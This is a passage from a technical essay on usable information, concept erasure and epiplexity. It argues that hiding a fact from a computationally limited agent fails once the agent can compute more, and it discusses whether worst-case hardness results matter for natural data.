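where H_V(Y) is the lowest uncertainty the observer can reach without seeing T. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If T is a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key system, and the observer has the public key, T contains all the information in the original message. For a reader who cannot break the encryption, the usable information is close to zero.

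Usable information is also easier to measure from samples than mutual information. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by the sum of two terms. The first measures how flexible the rules in V are, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. The second is 0.047 bits for a million samples and 99% confidence, if the logarithm of every predicted probability lies between −5 and 5 nats. The bound assumes that one can find the best rule in V for the sample. Neural network training may not find it, in which case the estimate could understate the leak.

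The main weakness is that computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the secret, but it makes the secret readable. LEACE has this weakness because it hides a concept only from linear predictors. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on three datasets with features trained to hide attributes such as race or gender. The features hid the attribute well from the kind of neural network used in training, but other kinds could still extract it.

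It is therefore safer to choose a large set V. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, study representations that let the rules in V predict the label but not tell apart inputs with the same label. They prove that a representation that hides these differences from a set of rules also hides them from any subset. They also prove that, given such a representation, if each input has one correct label, every rule in V that best fits the training data achieves the lowest possible loss on new data. But finding such a representation means training an encoder against predictors that are trained to detect the hidden differences, which they acknowledge can be hard.

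An observer's limits can make information look larger as well as smaller. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the program that gives the shortest description of the data within a time limit, counting the program's own length. The time-bounded entropy is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given that program. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. For a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n, they prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n for polynomial-time observers, although its true entropy is k.

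A limited checker can overestimate the total information in a deterministic function's output but can't underestimate it, so its measurement is a safe upper bound. It can, however, underestimate what the output reveals about a secret, because a stronger observer could extract more, up to the full mutual information.

An epistemic exclusion is meant to keep a fact from the agent itself, so encrypting a stored fact excludes it only as long as the agent cannot decrypt it. The agent can also work out some facts without storing them. In his entry, Yudkowsky asks how a good mathematician could avoid knowing whether 333 is prime. Because the answer is certain, its entropy is zero, and no limit on mutual information can exclude it. An agent that can multiply 3 by 111 can work it out at any time. Excluding such a fact would require a limit on what the agent computes.

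### Do worst-case results matter for natural data?

The tables in the hardness proofs are artificial, and many of the proofs rule out only approximations with tiny errors. On ordinary data, simple methods can do very well, as Tan and colleagues' Pareto Mapper did on letters. A designer can therefore reasonably expect a good heuristic to find an encoder close to the minimum.

But a proof that an algorithm always succeeds has to cover tables that nobody has tested. Proving that it succeeds on nearly all natural tables would require a mathematical description of which tables are natural. The data may also come from someone who wants the algorithm to fail. In an agent that learns its own representations, the tables depend on the agent's earlier choices, so they may not resemble the ones used in tests.

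How much hardness matters depends on the guarantee. It does not affect a cap on total information, because a cap does not require finding an optimum. To guarantee a near-minimum or an exact minimum, a designer can use a heuristic to search for an encoder and then prove a lower bound for that one table. The proof needs to cover only the encoder that will be used, and if the bound and the result are too far apart, the designer can see that the method has failed.

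A proof for one table also depends on the probabilities in the table. When these are estimated from a sample, the statistical error may be much larger than the errors in the hardness theorems. For example, the bound by Shamir and colleagues allows an error of about a third of a bit for ten outputs, even with a million samples. But for choosing among acceptable answers, the computational limit of 1.44 bits can be larger than the statistical error.
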